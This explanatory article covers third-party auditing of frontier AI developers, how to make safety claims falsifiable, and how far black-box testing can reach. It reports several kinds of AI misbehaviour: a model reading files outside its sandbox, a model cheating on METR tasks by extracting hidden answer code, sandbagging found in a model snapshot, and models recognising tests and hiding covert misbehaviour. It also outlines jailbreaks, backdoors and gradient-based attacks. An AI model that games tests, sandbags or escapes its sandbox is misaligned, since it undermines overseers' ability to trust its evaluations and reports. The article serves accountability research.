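# Third-party AI auditing and accountability for safety claims that outsiders cannot check

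## What a third-party AI audit is and who takes part

A third-party AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI developer by an independent body, which uses non-public evidence to verify the developer's claims or judge whether it complies with a standard. Airlines, food producers and listed companies have long undergone examinations of this kind, but frontier developers, the companies that build general-purpose AI at or near the most capable level, mostly have not. Although they publish a good deal about the safety of their models, they produce most of the evidence themselves and keep most of it private.

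### A safety claim and the evidence for it

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contains a typical example of a safety claim that outsiders cannot check. A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic runs automated monitoring over its internal traffic, which includes staff use and test runs. It states that this monitoring found no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test), no overtly malicious actions, and no long-horizon deception or evasion of oversight.

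| In the published account | Missing from it |
|---|---|
| The kinds of lesser misbehavior that the monitoring did find | Full transcripts of those episodes |
| Ceilings on their frequency: under 0.01% of monitored completions (model responses), under 0.001% for the rarest kinds | The number of completions monitored and of episodes found |
| A few sample cases of each kind, with short quotations | How Anthropic chose the samples |
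| A pointer to a redacted Risk Report for the monitoring method | How often the monitor overlooks what it looks for |
| One incident that an outside testing partner noticed | Two further observations by outside partners |

Without the totals, readers cannot tell how many episodes "under 0.01%" represents. It would mean fewer than ten in a hundred thousand completions, but could mean several thousand in a hundred million. Anthropic says that it needs third-party approval to describe the two partner observations, and that it considers neither as concerning as the incident it did report, in which Fable 5.1 read files outside its sandbox (the closed environment in which the partner was testing it) in one of thousands of trials. Readers cannot check whether the claim is true, though none of this suggests that it is false. Anthropic also notes that its own evaluations missed the sandbox case and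 some earlier incidents in cybersecurity tests, which external evaluators caught.

Anyone checking a safety claim has to know which version or part of an AI system it covers. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model behaves. A checkpoint, or snapshot, is a copy of the weights saved at one moment in training, and a test result strictly applies only to the checkpoint that the testers used. The chain of thought is the text a model writes while working toward an answer, which a monitor can read for signs of trouble. Safeguards are protections that a developer puts in or around a model, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Two products can have the same weights but different safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as the same underlying model, with strong biology and cybersecurity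 safeguards on Fable, which anyone may use. A claim about what Fable refuses to do may therefore be false of Mythos.

A company safety framework is the developer's own statement of which levels of dangerous capability it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI announced in its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra that the model was its first to reach the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, and that the company had strengthened its protections accordingly. A developer may revise its safety documents after publishing them. OpenAI (2026) amended the GPT-6 Astra system card on September 22 to note that it had updated some of the alignment evaluations, and added results from the new versions in an appendix.

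### Evaluation, verification, assessment and audit

People in the field use the words "evaluation", "verification", "assessment" and "audit" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines each one. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterizes or analyzes the properties of a model, a system or the organization that runs it. Verification is checking whether a specific claim is true. Assessment is any work that involves either or both. An audit is an assessment in which a qualified party systematically examines an organization's records, technology and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards.

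In Anthropic's case, measuring how often Fable 5.1 works around restrictions would be an evaluation, and checking the monitoring logs to confirm that they contain no flagged sandbagging would be verification. An audit could include both, and would probably also examine whether the monitor can recognize sandbagging at all, who reviews its alerts, and whether the company followed its own framework in deciding to release the model. Most published work on frontier models is evaluation, and a reader who mistakes it for an audit will assume that it included checks nobody made.

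Checks also differ in who does them. In a first-party check, the developer examines itself. Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation organization Humane Intelligence, described this as the standard practice in a keynote summarized in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". First-party checks can be thorough. Anthropic gave an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, access to many of its internal Slack channels and asked it to compare the draft alignment chapter with what staff were saying there. The model judged the draft accurate, with reservations about what the company had left out, and Anthropic published that judgment. But Anthropic built the model, wrote its instructions and chose what it could read.

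A second-party check is done by someone outside the developer who has a stake in the relationship, typically a customer inspecting a supplier. The safety tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025 were closer to second-party checks than to third-party ones because each tester, though outside the company it examined, was a direct competitor.

A third party has no such stake, but the label doesn't specify who ordered the work. ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance work beyond ordinary financial audits, separates five roles: the party responsible for what is examined, whoever measures it, the party that commissions the engagement, the practitioner who gives the conclusion, and the users who rely on it. BABL AI's *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* applies these roles to AI. The commissioning party may be a regulator or the developer.

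### The parties

The developer makes the claims and, in nearly all cases, decides who sees the evidence. Private auditors, who more often call themselves evaluators or assessors, are mostly small research organizations. METR, a nonprofit, measures how much work models can do unaided and has reviewed a developer's risk report. Apollo Research is best known for testing whether models deceive the people overseeing them, and Transluce builds tools for examining how models behave. Private auditors generally negotiate each contract individually, and outsiders rarely see the terms. A few auditors now place staff inside developers.

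Governments have their own testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which have both tested models before release. Both countries belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its members, nine countries and the European Union, are developing common measurement methods, and the network calls third-party evaluators crucial to trusted adoption of AI. The US standards agency NIST, CAISI's parent, has also started a program of independent model evaluations on blind test data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

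Another group tries to define a good audit. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) as a nonprofit think tank that wants to make frontier auditing effective and universal, but does not plan to conduct audits itself beyond some pilot projects. AVERI is a founding member of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations, and its staff helped write the forum's first standard, AEF-1, which Brundage calls an early "bronze standard". The developers' own body, the Frontier Model Forum, has narrower ambitions. It describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims, add independence of method and supplement the company's expertise "where appropriate" (Frontier Model Forum, 2025). That wording seems to let the developer decide when an outside check is appropriate, whereas AVERI wants every frontier developer to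 undergo one.

Buyers, insurers and regulators rely on the findings. A hospital or government agency choosing a model can seldom test it in depth, and a shared audit would spare each buyer from trying. Insurers need data to price the risk, and some exclude AI-related harm from their policies because they lack that data. Regulators need to know whether a company did what it said. Brundage and colleagues also argue that if nobody can tell a careful developer from a careless competitor, the careful one spends money on caution while the competitor makes the same claims for less.

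Members of the public also use outside findings. In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of the thresholds for autonomy risk in the company's safety framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, rejected that judgment, citing a METR estimate, published only days before, that AI was speeding up research and development inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially as much as 3. The estimate does not settle whether the model crossed the threshold, but it gave an outsider evidence beyond the company's own account.

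### Why publishing more is not enough

An alternative to auditing is for developers to publish everything. Brundage and colleagues think developers should publish more than they do, but two obstacles would remain even if they did.

Some of the evidence is secret for good reason. It may contain personal data or trade secrets, or it may help an attacker. The UK AI Security Institute summarizes a piece by its Canadian counterpart that argues for maximum transparency about an evaluation's purpose and methods. The Canadian institute would still withhold datasets on weapons and cyberattacks, and details of jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. Publishing this material would make it available to people who might misuse it, and would spoil the tests if the questions ended up in later models' training data. But a developer with something to hide can give the same reasons for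 secrecy, and the public can't check them without an auditor who reads the material in confidence.

The share of evidence that must stay private will probably grow, because a developer may run its most dangerous systems only inside the company, where outsiders have no public product to test.

The other obstacle is that much of the evidence misleads readers without training, even when all of it is public. Anthropic's September card has a table on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads. In one coding test, attacks succeeded 9.26% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 0.3% of the time against the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5. But Fable's cybersecurity filter had passed 95% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable answered itself. Anthropic explains this beneath the table, where a careful reader will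 find it, but a buyer who saw only the two rates could reasonably conclude that Fable is about thirty times easier to hijack. The same pages also correct an error that no reader could have found. Earlier system cards had labeled some models' results "without thinking" when they came from runs in which the model was thinking. Gray Swan, the outside firm that ran those tests, discovered the mistake in its own work.

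AI systems also behave less consistently than ordinary software. As Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains, the same input can give different outputs on different runs, so a single published demonstration is weak evidence of how often a behavior occurs.

### From verifiable claims to frontier auditing

The case for outside auditors of AI predates the current models. By 2020, more than 80 AI organizations had published non-binding ethical principles, and outsiders had few ways to check whether the organizations followed them. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020) proposed moving from principles to verifiable claims, which it defined as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed using evidence and argument. Such claims do not require mathematical proof. The paper compared this to air travel, where passengers trust an aircraft because of the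 institutions and technology behind it, regardless of what the manufacturer advertises.

The report, which grew out of a workshop in April 2019, made recommendations on ten mechanisms, from secure hardware to rewards for people who find flaws. The first mechanism was third-party auditing, for which the report recommended only a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits. Nobody had yet established techniques for auditing AI systems. The group doubted that licensing AI auditors was feasible in such a varied field, and left open whether the auditors should be public or private.

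Miles Brundage led the 2020 report while working at OpenAI. He later co-founded AVERI and led its January 2026 paper, which describes a narrower and more demanding kind of audit. Brundage and colleagues now define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a frontier developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both require deep and secure access to non-public information. The group concentrates on models whose weights the developer keeps to itself, and wants auditors to examine the whole organization, including systems it uses only internally. They grade audits by how much the auditor had to take on trust.

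They concede that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist at the end of 2025. Most evaluators could only send a model inputs and look at the outputs, and most assessments were one-off. The closest example they found was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four grades.

### Private auditors and public ones

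The 2026 paper recommends private auditors under public oversight. Governments would set minimum requirements for competence and independence, accredit or supervise the auditors, and impose consequences for negligent or misleading work. Brundage and colleagues argue that most governments have trouble hiring and keeping enough specialists and cannot match the pace of the industry. They also want to avoid concentrating power over AI oversight in one institution, as would happen if a government that already regulates AI and uses it for national security also did the auditing.

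Several of the paper's contributors work for organizations that might carry out such audits or sell insurance based on them, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which also funds AVERI. These interests are a reason to look closely at the case for government auditors, which is stronger than the paper suggests, though they don't make the paper's argument wrong.

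The first advantage of public institutes is authority. A developer can turn away a private auditor that has no legal backing. One of the options in the 2020 report was an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions. Governments have influence even without such powers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the company showed the US government its plans and its models' capabilities before launch and, at the government's request, began with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners. A private auditor would be unlikely to obtain that by asking. Public institutes also do not depend on fees from the companies they examine. Dependence on such fees contributed to the failures of financial auditing at Enron and Wirecard.

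Government institutes also have a good record so far. The 2026 paper itself credits UK AISI and CAISI with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release. It also reports that the few trials of deeper access, such as access to chains of thought and internal documents, took place with government institutes. This weakens the claim that governments lack the expertise, though testing a handful of models is much less work than auditing every frontier developer continuously. Independence is harder for them, because a government may be a large customer of the company it audits or may want a domestic company to beat its foreign rivals.

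A mixed system therefore depends heavily on how well its public half works. Brundage and colleagues cite the Boeing 737 MAX crashes as a warning against excessive self-certification and deference to a manufacturer. An AI regulator could similarly defer to private auditors if it lacked the skill to recognize a poor audit. A government that leaves audits to private firms can employ fewer specialists, but it still needs some who could do the audits themselves.

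## Stating a safety claim so that it can be checked

To check a safety claim, people need to know what observation would prove it wrong, but many published claims don't specify this. *What Did We Actually Measure?* (Batalis, 2026) suggests asking of any result what the testers measured and which claims that measurement supports.

### Five kinds of claim

A capability claim concerns what a model can do. For example, OpenAI said in 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of crossing its high-risk threshold (quoted in Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, 2025). In November 2026 it rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement and rated GPT-6.2 Sol, released with it, below High (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier*, 2026). A tester who got Sol to perform at the High level would disprove Sol's rating.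 A failed attempt would be much weaker evidence that the rating is correct, since better prompts or tools might have succeeded. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, accept behavioral tests as sufficient evidence that a model has a capability, but not as evidence that it has no hidden objective.

A propensity claim concerns what a model tends to do. Developers often say that a new model is "safer than its predecessor". Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company says this, it means the model scored better on a set of evaluations someone built. A higher rate of bad behavior in a fair sample of ordinary use would disprove the claim, but only if the developer has specified which behavior and uses it means.

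A safeguard claim is about how well a protection works. *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Meta claimed a "98% bioweapons refusal rate" for its Muse Spark model. Someone who gets dangerous answers to more than 2% of their requests has shown that the rate doesn't hold for those requests, which may differ from Meta's.

Practice claims concern what the company did. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was beginning embedded assessments with four outside organizations (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Those organizations can easily confirm or deny this. Other practice claims are harder to check and matter more. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) was reassured by the company's practice of not training against the chain of thought, which means not penalizing a model for what it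 writes there. A single training run that did so would disprove the claim, but an outsider could hardly detect that run by questioning the finished model.

A company's commitment about what it will do becomes falsifiable once it states a deadline and the minimum that would fulfill it. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on September 12, 2026 to match Anthropic's promise of what Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls "independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access". Mowshowitz thinks that the November agreements fall short of this. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling a separate set of commitments, the White House Accord, and doesn't mention Altman's pledge. Mowshowitz still hopes that the pilot will lead to fuller access, but without a deadline a company can always say that fuller access is still to come.

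Outside testing covers these five kinds unevenly. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes such tests as additional evidence about capabilities and safety mitigations. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. Testing the model cannot show whether staff followed a procedure.

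### Why a claim resists checking

Some safety claims are too vague to be shown false. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives the example "acceptably safe for document summarisation" in approved business settings, and treats it as a placeholder for more specific claims. A claim that compares the system with its previous version on named benchmarks is easier to check, but it doesn't establish that the previous version was safe. Giving auditors better access does little to fix vagueness. They may learn from internal documents what threshold the staff had in mind, but the public claim stays vague until the company rewrites it.

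According to *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026), a rewritten safety claim should keep the original wording and add the property at issue, the scoring rule, whether a higher score means safer or riskier, the model version, the intended use and the source of the evidence. It should also state whether the claim is that something can happen, that it happens at a certain rate, or that the rate stays below a threshold.

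Other claims are clear enough, but the company withholds the evidence. Anthropic, for example, published ceilings on how often its models misbehaved but not the number of completions it had monitored. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues more broadly that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic fail to draw out their models' full abilities and share too little for outsiders to tell how much they underestimate those abilities. Access to the withheld evidence solves this problem almost by definition, provided that the auditor can choose what to look at.

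For some claims, nobody has a reliable method of checking yet. METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate was 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The last figure is well beyond the range where METR trusts measurements from its tasks.

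METR had unusually good access, including to a version of Sol without safeguards and to the raw chain of thought, but still didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It based its conclusion that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art largely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

Access can still help researchers develop a method. Seth and Sankarapu cite an experiment with linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, which caught 95–99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. The researchers needed weights and activations that independent verifiers do not normally get. Even with this access, Seth and Sankarapu consider such techniques too immature to settle whether a model has hidden objectives.

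Finally, the system may have changed since the test. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, received GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, three weeks before its release. One of its benchmarks asks a model to help evade the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. With the separate biological filters switched off, the first variant refused 2.1% of these requests. SecureBio told OpenAI, and an updated variant refused all of them (SecureBio, *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). Both variants had the same underlying checkpoint, so even a claim that named the checkpoint would not have identified which variant was tested. Similarly, Apollo Research found sandbagging in a snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the released version may not have behaved the same way.

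Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. Auditors can solve this problem with continuing access, but not with one-off access. Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when they no longer apply. Readers shouldn't treat a claim as established while it remains uncheckable, even though it may be true.

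### Rewriting a claim about biological weapons

The claim "our safeguards stop the model from helping a novice make a biological weapon" leaves "stop", "helping" and "novice" undefined and doesn't identify the model. Clymer and colleagues offer usable definitions for misuse in general. They define a novice as someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, and a serious attempt as one that takes up more than two weeks of the novice's work. They grade help from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the same model without safeguards. They also replace "stop", which no safeguard can guarantee, with a limit on the expected harm.

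The rewritten claim below borrows from their argument. The model (M-7) and all the thresholds are invented. "Set B" is one specific configuration of filters, refusal training and account checks. "Route Y" is the only path to a weapon that the developer concedes the unprotected model would help with.

| Sub-claim and threshold | Version | Test | False if |
|---|---|---|---|
| On any route other than Y, the model improves a novice's success rate by at most 5 percentage points | M-7 without safeguards | Novices attempt harmless stand-in tasks, half with the model and half with web search only | The gain on any other route exceeds 5 points |
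| Getting the answers needed for route Y takes at least 60 days of evading safeguards | M-7 with set B | Paid red-teamers (testers who play the attacker), each with $30,000, work through a list of harmful requests | Any red-teamer finishes sooner |
| The model itself refuses at least 99% of harmful requests | M-7 with filters off | At least 300 new requests, drawn independently | The data leave room for a failure rate above 1% |
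| Refusal rates in tests and in ordinary use differ by at most 1 percentage point | M-7 with set B | The same requests, presented once as a test and once as ordinary use | The gap exceeds 1 point |
| The developer used none of the red team's prompts in training before the test | M-7 with set B | An auditor compares training data with the red team's logs | The auditor finds one match |
| The developer repairs the safeguards or restricts access within 30 days of a warning | Every version in public use | Practice drills and incident records | Any breach remains open on day 31 |

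The one-sentence claim about safeguards also contains a capability claim, a propensity claim, a practice claim and a commitment. The row with the filters off matters, even though the public never uses the model that way, because attackers can sometimes get past filters and developers switch them off for trusted users. Every variant of GPT-6.2 Astra with full production safeguards refused SecureBio's screening requests throughout, so that benchmark would not have contradicted the one-sentence claim, even though the model refused almost nothing with the filters off.

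Even a claim that a model "refuses" should define what counts as a refusal. In some cases the early variant replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio notes that this lowers the direct risk, but that a user could apply the method to a harmful sequence. A developer that counted these answers as refusals would report a higher refusal rate for the same behavior.

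### Joining the parts in a safety case

Besides listing sub-claims, someone has to argue that the system is safe enough if all of them are true. A safety case sets out that argument. The term comes from older safety engineering, and Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition from a British defense standard. The paper distinguishes an inability case, which argues that the model isn't capable of the harm, from a case that relies on mitigations. A developer has to make the second kind of case once the model has the dangerous capability.

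Clymer and colleagues build a mitigation case as a tree. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise a class of risk above a threshold T, and three claims support it:

- The assistant could raise the risk that far only by helping novices along one route.
- With the safeguards in place and the company's procedures followed, the risk along that route stays below T.
- The company will keep the safeguards working for as long as it offers the model.

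The middle claim carries most of the weight. To get from red-team results to a quantity of risk, they use what they call an uplift model:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here R is the expected yearly harm, a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the damage from a successful attempt. The chance of success after working for time t is p(t), and f(t) describes how long novices are willing to keep trying. The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R with no assistant.

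The calculation treats safeguards as a delay. Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use ten a day. Without safeguards, this takes ten days. If evading the safeguards for all 100 takes another 60 days, the novice's chance of success on day 70 is what it would have been on day 10 without them, and the novice may have quit by then. In a simulation with sample values, the risk took three months to cross the threshold after a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. With those values, a developer that responds within a month is fast enough. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and I'd treat the three months only as an illustration of the method.

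The argument for the safety claim holds only if every sub-claim in the tree is true. An auditor who is 95% sure of each of six sub-claims, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 74% sure that all six are true (0.95 to the sixth power).

Safety arguments often fail before anyone examines the numbers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) draws on an outside review of an argument that a model was unable to scheme, meaning to pursue unintended goals covertly. It recommends that developers name the exact version under review, define where the system begins and ends, and describe the environment in which it will run. Otherwise reviewers can't tell whether the evidence applies to the system the company is deploying. It also recommends that developers explain why they expect test results to carry over to real use, and that reviewers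 try to prove the system is unsafe. Apollo Research's work inside OpenAI also starts from four specific claims about whether models subvert their developers' control (*Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities*, 2026).

The example by Clymer and colleagues has weak points. Much of its evidence is expert assessment, including for the claim that the list of harmful requests is representative, so an auditor would have to examine the experts' reasoning too. They acknowledge that a one-month response is useless against a harm that takes days or needs only a few answers. They also assume that the model behaves the same way in testing as in use, partly because language models did not appear able to fake good behavior reliably enough to pass safety tests. That judgment was made in 2025 and has since lost more credibility than the rest of the argument.

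### The arithmetic of a clean test

Suppose that testers make n attempts to produce a failure and none succeeds. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of producing a failure, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only one time in twenty:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If n independent attempts produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate p solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p, so the bound is roughly 3/n. After 300 attempts without a failure, the true rate could still be close to 1%, or 10,000 failures in a million attempts. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 attempts without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a tester then needs about 470 attempts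 instead of 300 to support the same 1% bound.

In Anthropic's coding test of prompt injection, no attack succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Even on the generous assumption that those attempts were independent, the formula gives an upper bound of about 0.8% on the attack success rate. The result therefore can't show that Fable resists attack better than Sonnet 5, against which 0.3% of attacks succeeded. A refusal rate of 100% also means little without the number of requests, since after 30 refusals in a row the failure rate could still be nearly 10%.

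### Attackers who choose their attempts

Attackers learn from each refusal, vary prompts that nearly worked and share those that succeed, so their prompts are not a random sample. Even a user who learned nothing from refusals would have an even chance of getting at least one answer after about 35 requests, if the model refused 98% of requests and each outcome were independent.

The average failure rate across prompts is nearly irrelevant if an attacker has a universal jailbreak, a method that gets the model to answer any question as if it had no safeguards. For that attacker, the safeguards fail close to 100% of the time, even if they blocked all 30,000 ordinary prompts in a test. It is therefore better to count attackers than prompts. If 20 skilled red-teamers all fail to find a universal jailbreak, then by the same equation up to 14% of similar attackers could still find one, and a popular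 model may attract thousands of attackers. Clymer and colleagues avoid the problem in part by measuring how long each red-teamer takes, which gives information even when everyone eventually succeeds.

The way testers choose their attempts can also distort a rate. Anthropic urges caution about the frequencies from one of its own searches for misbehavior, because the search deliberately targeted interesting failures and often used details tailored to particular models. A model may have a lower rate only because the search missed the most revealing scenario for it. The 3/n formula overstates the evidence when testers reword a few questions many times, since 300 versions of ten questions may amount to little more than ten independent attempts.

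### Models that behave differently under test

The formula bounds the failure rate under test conditions, but a safety claim usually concerns the rate in ordinary use. Vishwarupe and colleagues call the difference between the two rates the Evaluation Differential. In their worked example, a model schemes in 5% of test cases and the developer claims a rate below 10% in use. If testing suppresses the behavior by 20 percentage points, the rate in use is 25% and the claim is false, even though the model passed the test. They assumed the 20 points for illustration, and nobody has measured such a gap for scheming in real use.

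However, there is evidence that models recognize tests. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite Anthropic research that found internal signs of recognition in about 26% of the problems in a software benchmark and 16% of a test for destructive coding, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Recognition alone doesn't prove that a model changes its behavior, but OpenAI and Apollo Research came closer to proving it when they found that suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested increased covert misbehavior.

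More attempts can't show whether a model behaves differently in test-like and ordinary settings if the tester averages the results across both. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this by comparing two imaginary models. One always behaves well in test-like settings and never in ordinary ones, while the other behaves well half the time in both. Over an equal mix of the two settings, each model scores one half, so the tester has to measure the settings separately to tell the models apart.

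Some claims hold despite a gap of this kind. If a model did something dangerous in a test, it can do it, at least under those conditions. A claim about how often it happens becomes weaker, and a claim that the rate stays under a threshold may be false. To check whether a claim holds, Vishwarupe and colleagues propose replaying the test tasks in a form that resembles ordinary use, on the same model version, and then removing suspected cues one at a time to see which ones change the behavior. This needs no access to the model's internals, but it fails for test tasks that have no counterpart in ordinary use.

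Developers have begun to publish part of the necessary evidence. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts, internal signs that the model thought it was being tested were linked to a concrete choice it made. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the card gives little or no estimate of how much those choices changed, or in which direction. A reader who wants to correct the card's misbehavior rates for test awareness therefore doesn't know whether to raise or lower them, or by how much.

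## Why testing a model's public outputs is not enough

A tester can count a model's refusals, or the attacks that fail against it, by sending it inputs and reading its answers. Most outside evaluators have had little more access than this, which is enough to check some claims. But it is not enough to check claims about what the developer trained the model on or how staff use an unfiltered version.

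### Four kinds of access

The terms for an auditor's access come mostly from software security, where a tester may or may not be able to read the code. For the claim that a model refuses at least 99% of harmful requests about biology, each kind of access in the table lets an auditor answer a question that the kind above it does not.

| Access | What the auditor has | A question it can answer |
|---|---|---|
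| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Does the model refuse these 300 requests? |
| Gray-box | Also some internals, such as output probabilities or activations | When the model refused, how close did it come to answering? |
| White-box | All weights and internal computations, and the ability to modify them | Would a little retraining make the model answer? |
| Outside-the-box | Information about how the developer built and uses the model | Did the developer train the model on these 300 requests beforehand? |

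Output probabilities are the chances the model assigns to each possible next word. They differ between a refusal the model was almost certain to give and one that was only slightly more likely than a helpful answer, even though the two read the same. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while processing an input.

Outside-the-box access to a developer's documents and white-box access to a model's weights give an auditor different evidence. An auditor with only the documents cannot test the model, and one with only the weights cannot look up what the developer trained on or why it approved a release.

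Some sources define these terms differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines grey-box access as having the logs, prompts and tool records of a running system but none of the model's internals, which is what a business has when it runs someone else's model. It also counts training data as part of white-box access. Because definitions vary, readers of an audit report that mentions "grey-box access" can't tell what the auditor saw unless the report lists it.

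### The 2024 case against black-box audits

When Casper, Ezell and colleagues wrote *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), voluntary outside audits of leading proprietary models relied mainly on black-box access, as far as the public knew. Google had defended that approach in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over its draft AI Act. It said that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, and gave input/output auditing as an example.

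A black-box tester can try only a tiny share of a model's possible inputs, and has to guess which ones matter. These tests can reveal failures, but finding none proves little without further assumptions. For instance, they can easily miss a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger.

A black-box tester also sees only the combined behavior of the model and any filters around it. If a harmful request gets no answer, the tester may not know whether the model refused it or a filter blocked it, and so can't predict what will happen when the developer turns the filter off for a trusted customer. A developer that knows the test questions can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because language models' explanations often don't match the process that produced the answer.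 Testers can also learn little about the cause of a fault from outputs alone, so the main remedy available is to train the model on the failing examples, which may fix only those.

Casper and colleagues explain that deeper access would let an auditor use gradients to attack the model. Gradients show how a small change in each part of an input would change the output, so software can use them to search for inputs that make the model fail. For image models, this works much better than searching without them. Text is harder because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount, but researchers have found ways around that. Attackers were already using such white-box methods against GPT-4 and Claude 2, which auditors could examine only from outside. They developed several of the most effective attacks on those models by computing an attack on an open model and then trying it on the closed ones.

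An auditor with access to a model's weights and activations can disturb its internal state directly instead of searching for an input that makes it misbehave. A model that still behaves well under this treatment has passed a harder test. Activations can also show what information the model is using. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With only outputs, the auditor has to collect examples and look for pandering. With activations, the auditor can train a classifier to predict from the model's internal state whether the user claimed to be liberal or conservative. If no classifier can do this, the model probably isn't tailoring its answers to the user's politics. Few models would pass this test, however, because a capable model will nearly always keep track of what the user just said.

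Fine-tuning, or training the model further on a small set of examples, tests whether a dangerous ability is gone or merely dormant. Several studies the paper cites found that a few harmful examples could undo almost all of a language model's safety training. This matters most if someone could steal the weights or if the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

Access to documentation, code and data saves auditors time and helps them find the causes of problems. A developer may have spent weeks finding settings that make fine-tuning work, and an auditor without those settings has to repeat the search. An auditor who sees internal test results can avoid duplicating tests and check whether the company acted on bad results. Sometimes the problem is in the data itself, as when outside researchers found child-abuse material in widely used training sets by examining the sets rather than the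 models.

Casper and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that white-box and outside-the-box access allow much more scrutiny than black-box access alone. They also concede that some black-box attacks are competitive with white-box ones, particularly against language models, where human-written prompts were among the most effective attacks. The paper surveys experiments up to early 2024, many of them on image classifiers and on language models that developers have since replaced. It shows that white-box methods can do things black-box methods can't, but it doesn't measure how much they improve an audit.

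### Experiments since 2024

Researchers have since measured this directly, often by hiding a flaw in a model and asking teams with different access to find it. In one auditing game from 2025, a team with the weights and training data uncovered a model's hidden objective, but a team limited to the model's public interface did not. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) cite that result and add a more systematic test. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks, and varied how many of the audited model's internal layers a probe could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was.

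The first task was to estimate how differently a model treats two groups of people. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers for this and found that deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, whereas more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe was large enough. This makes sense because the gap between the groups is a property of the outputs.

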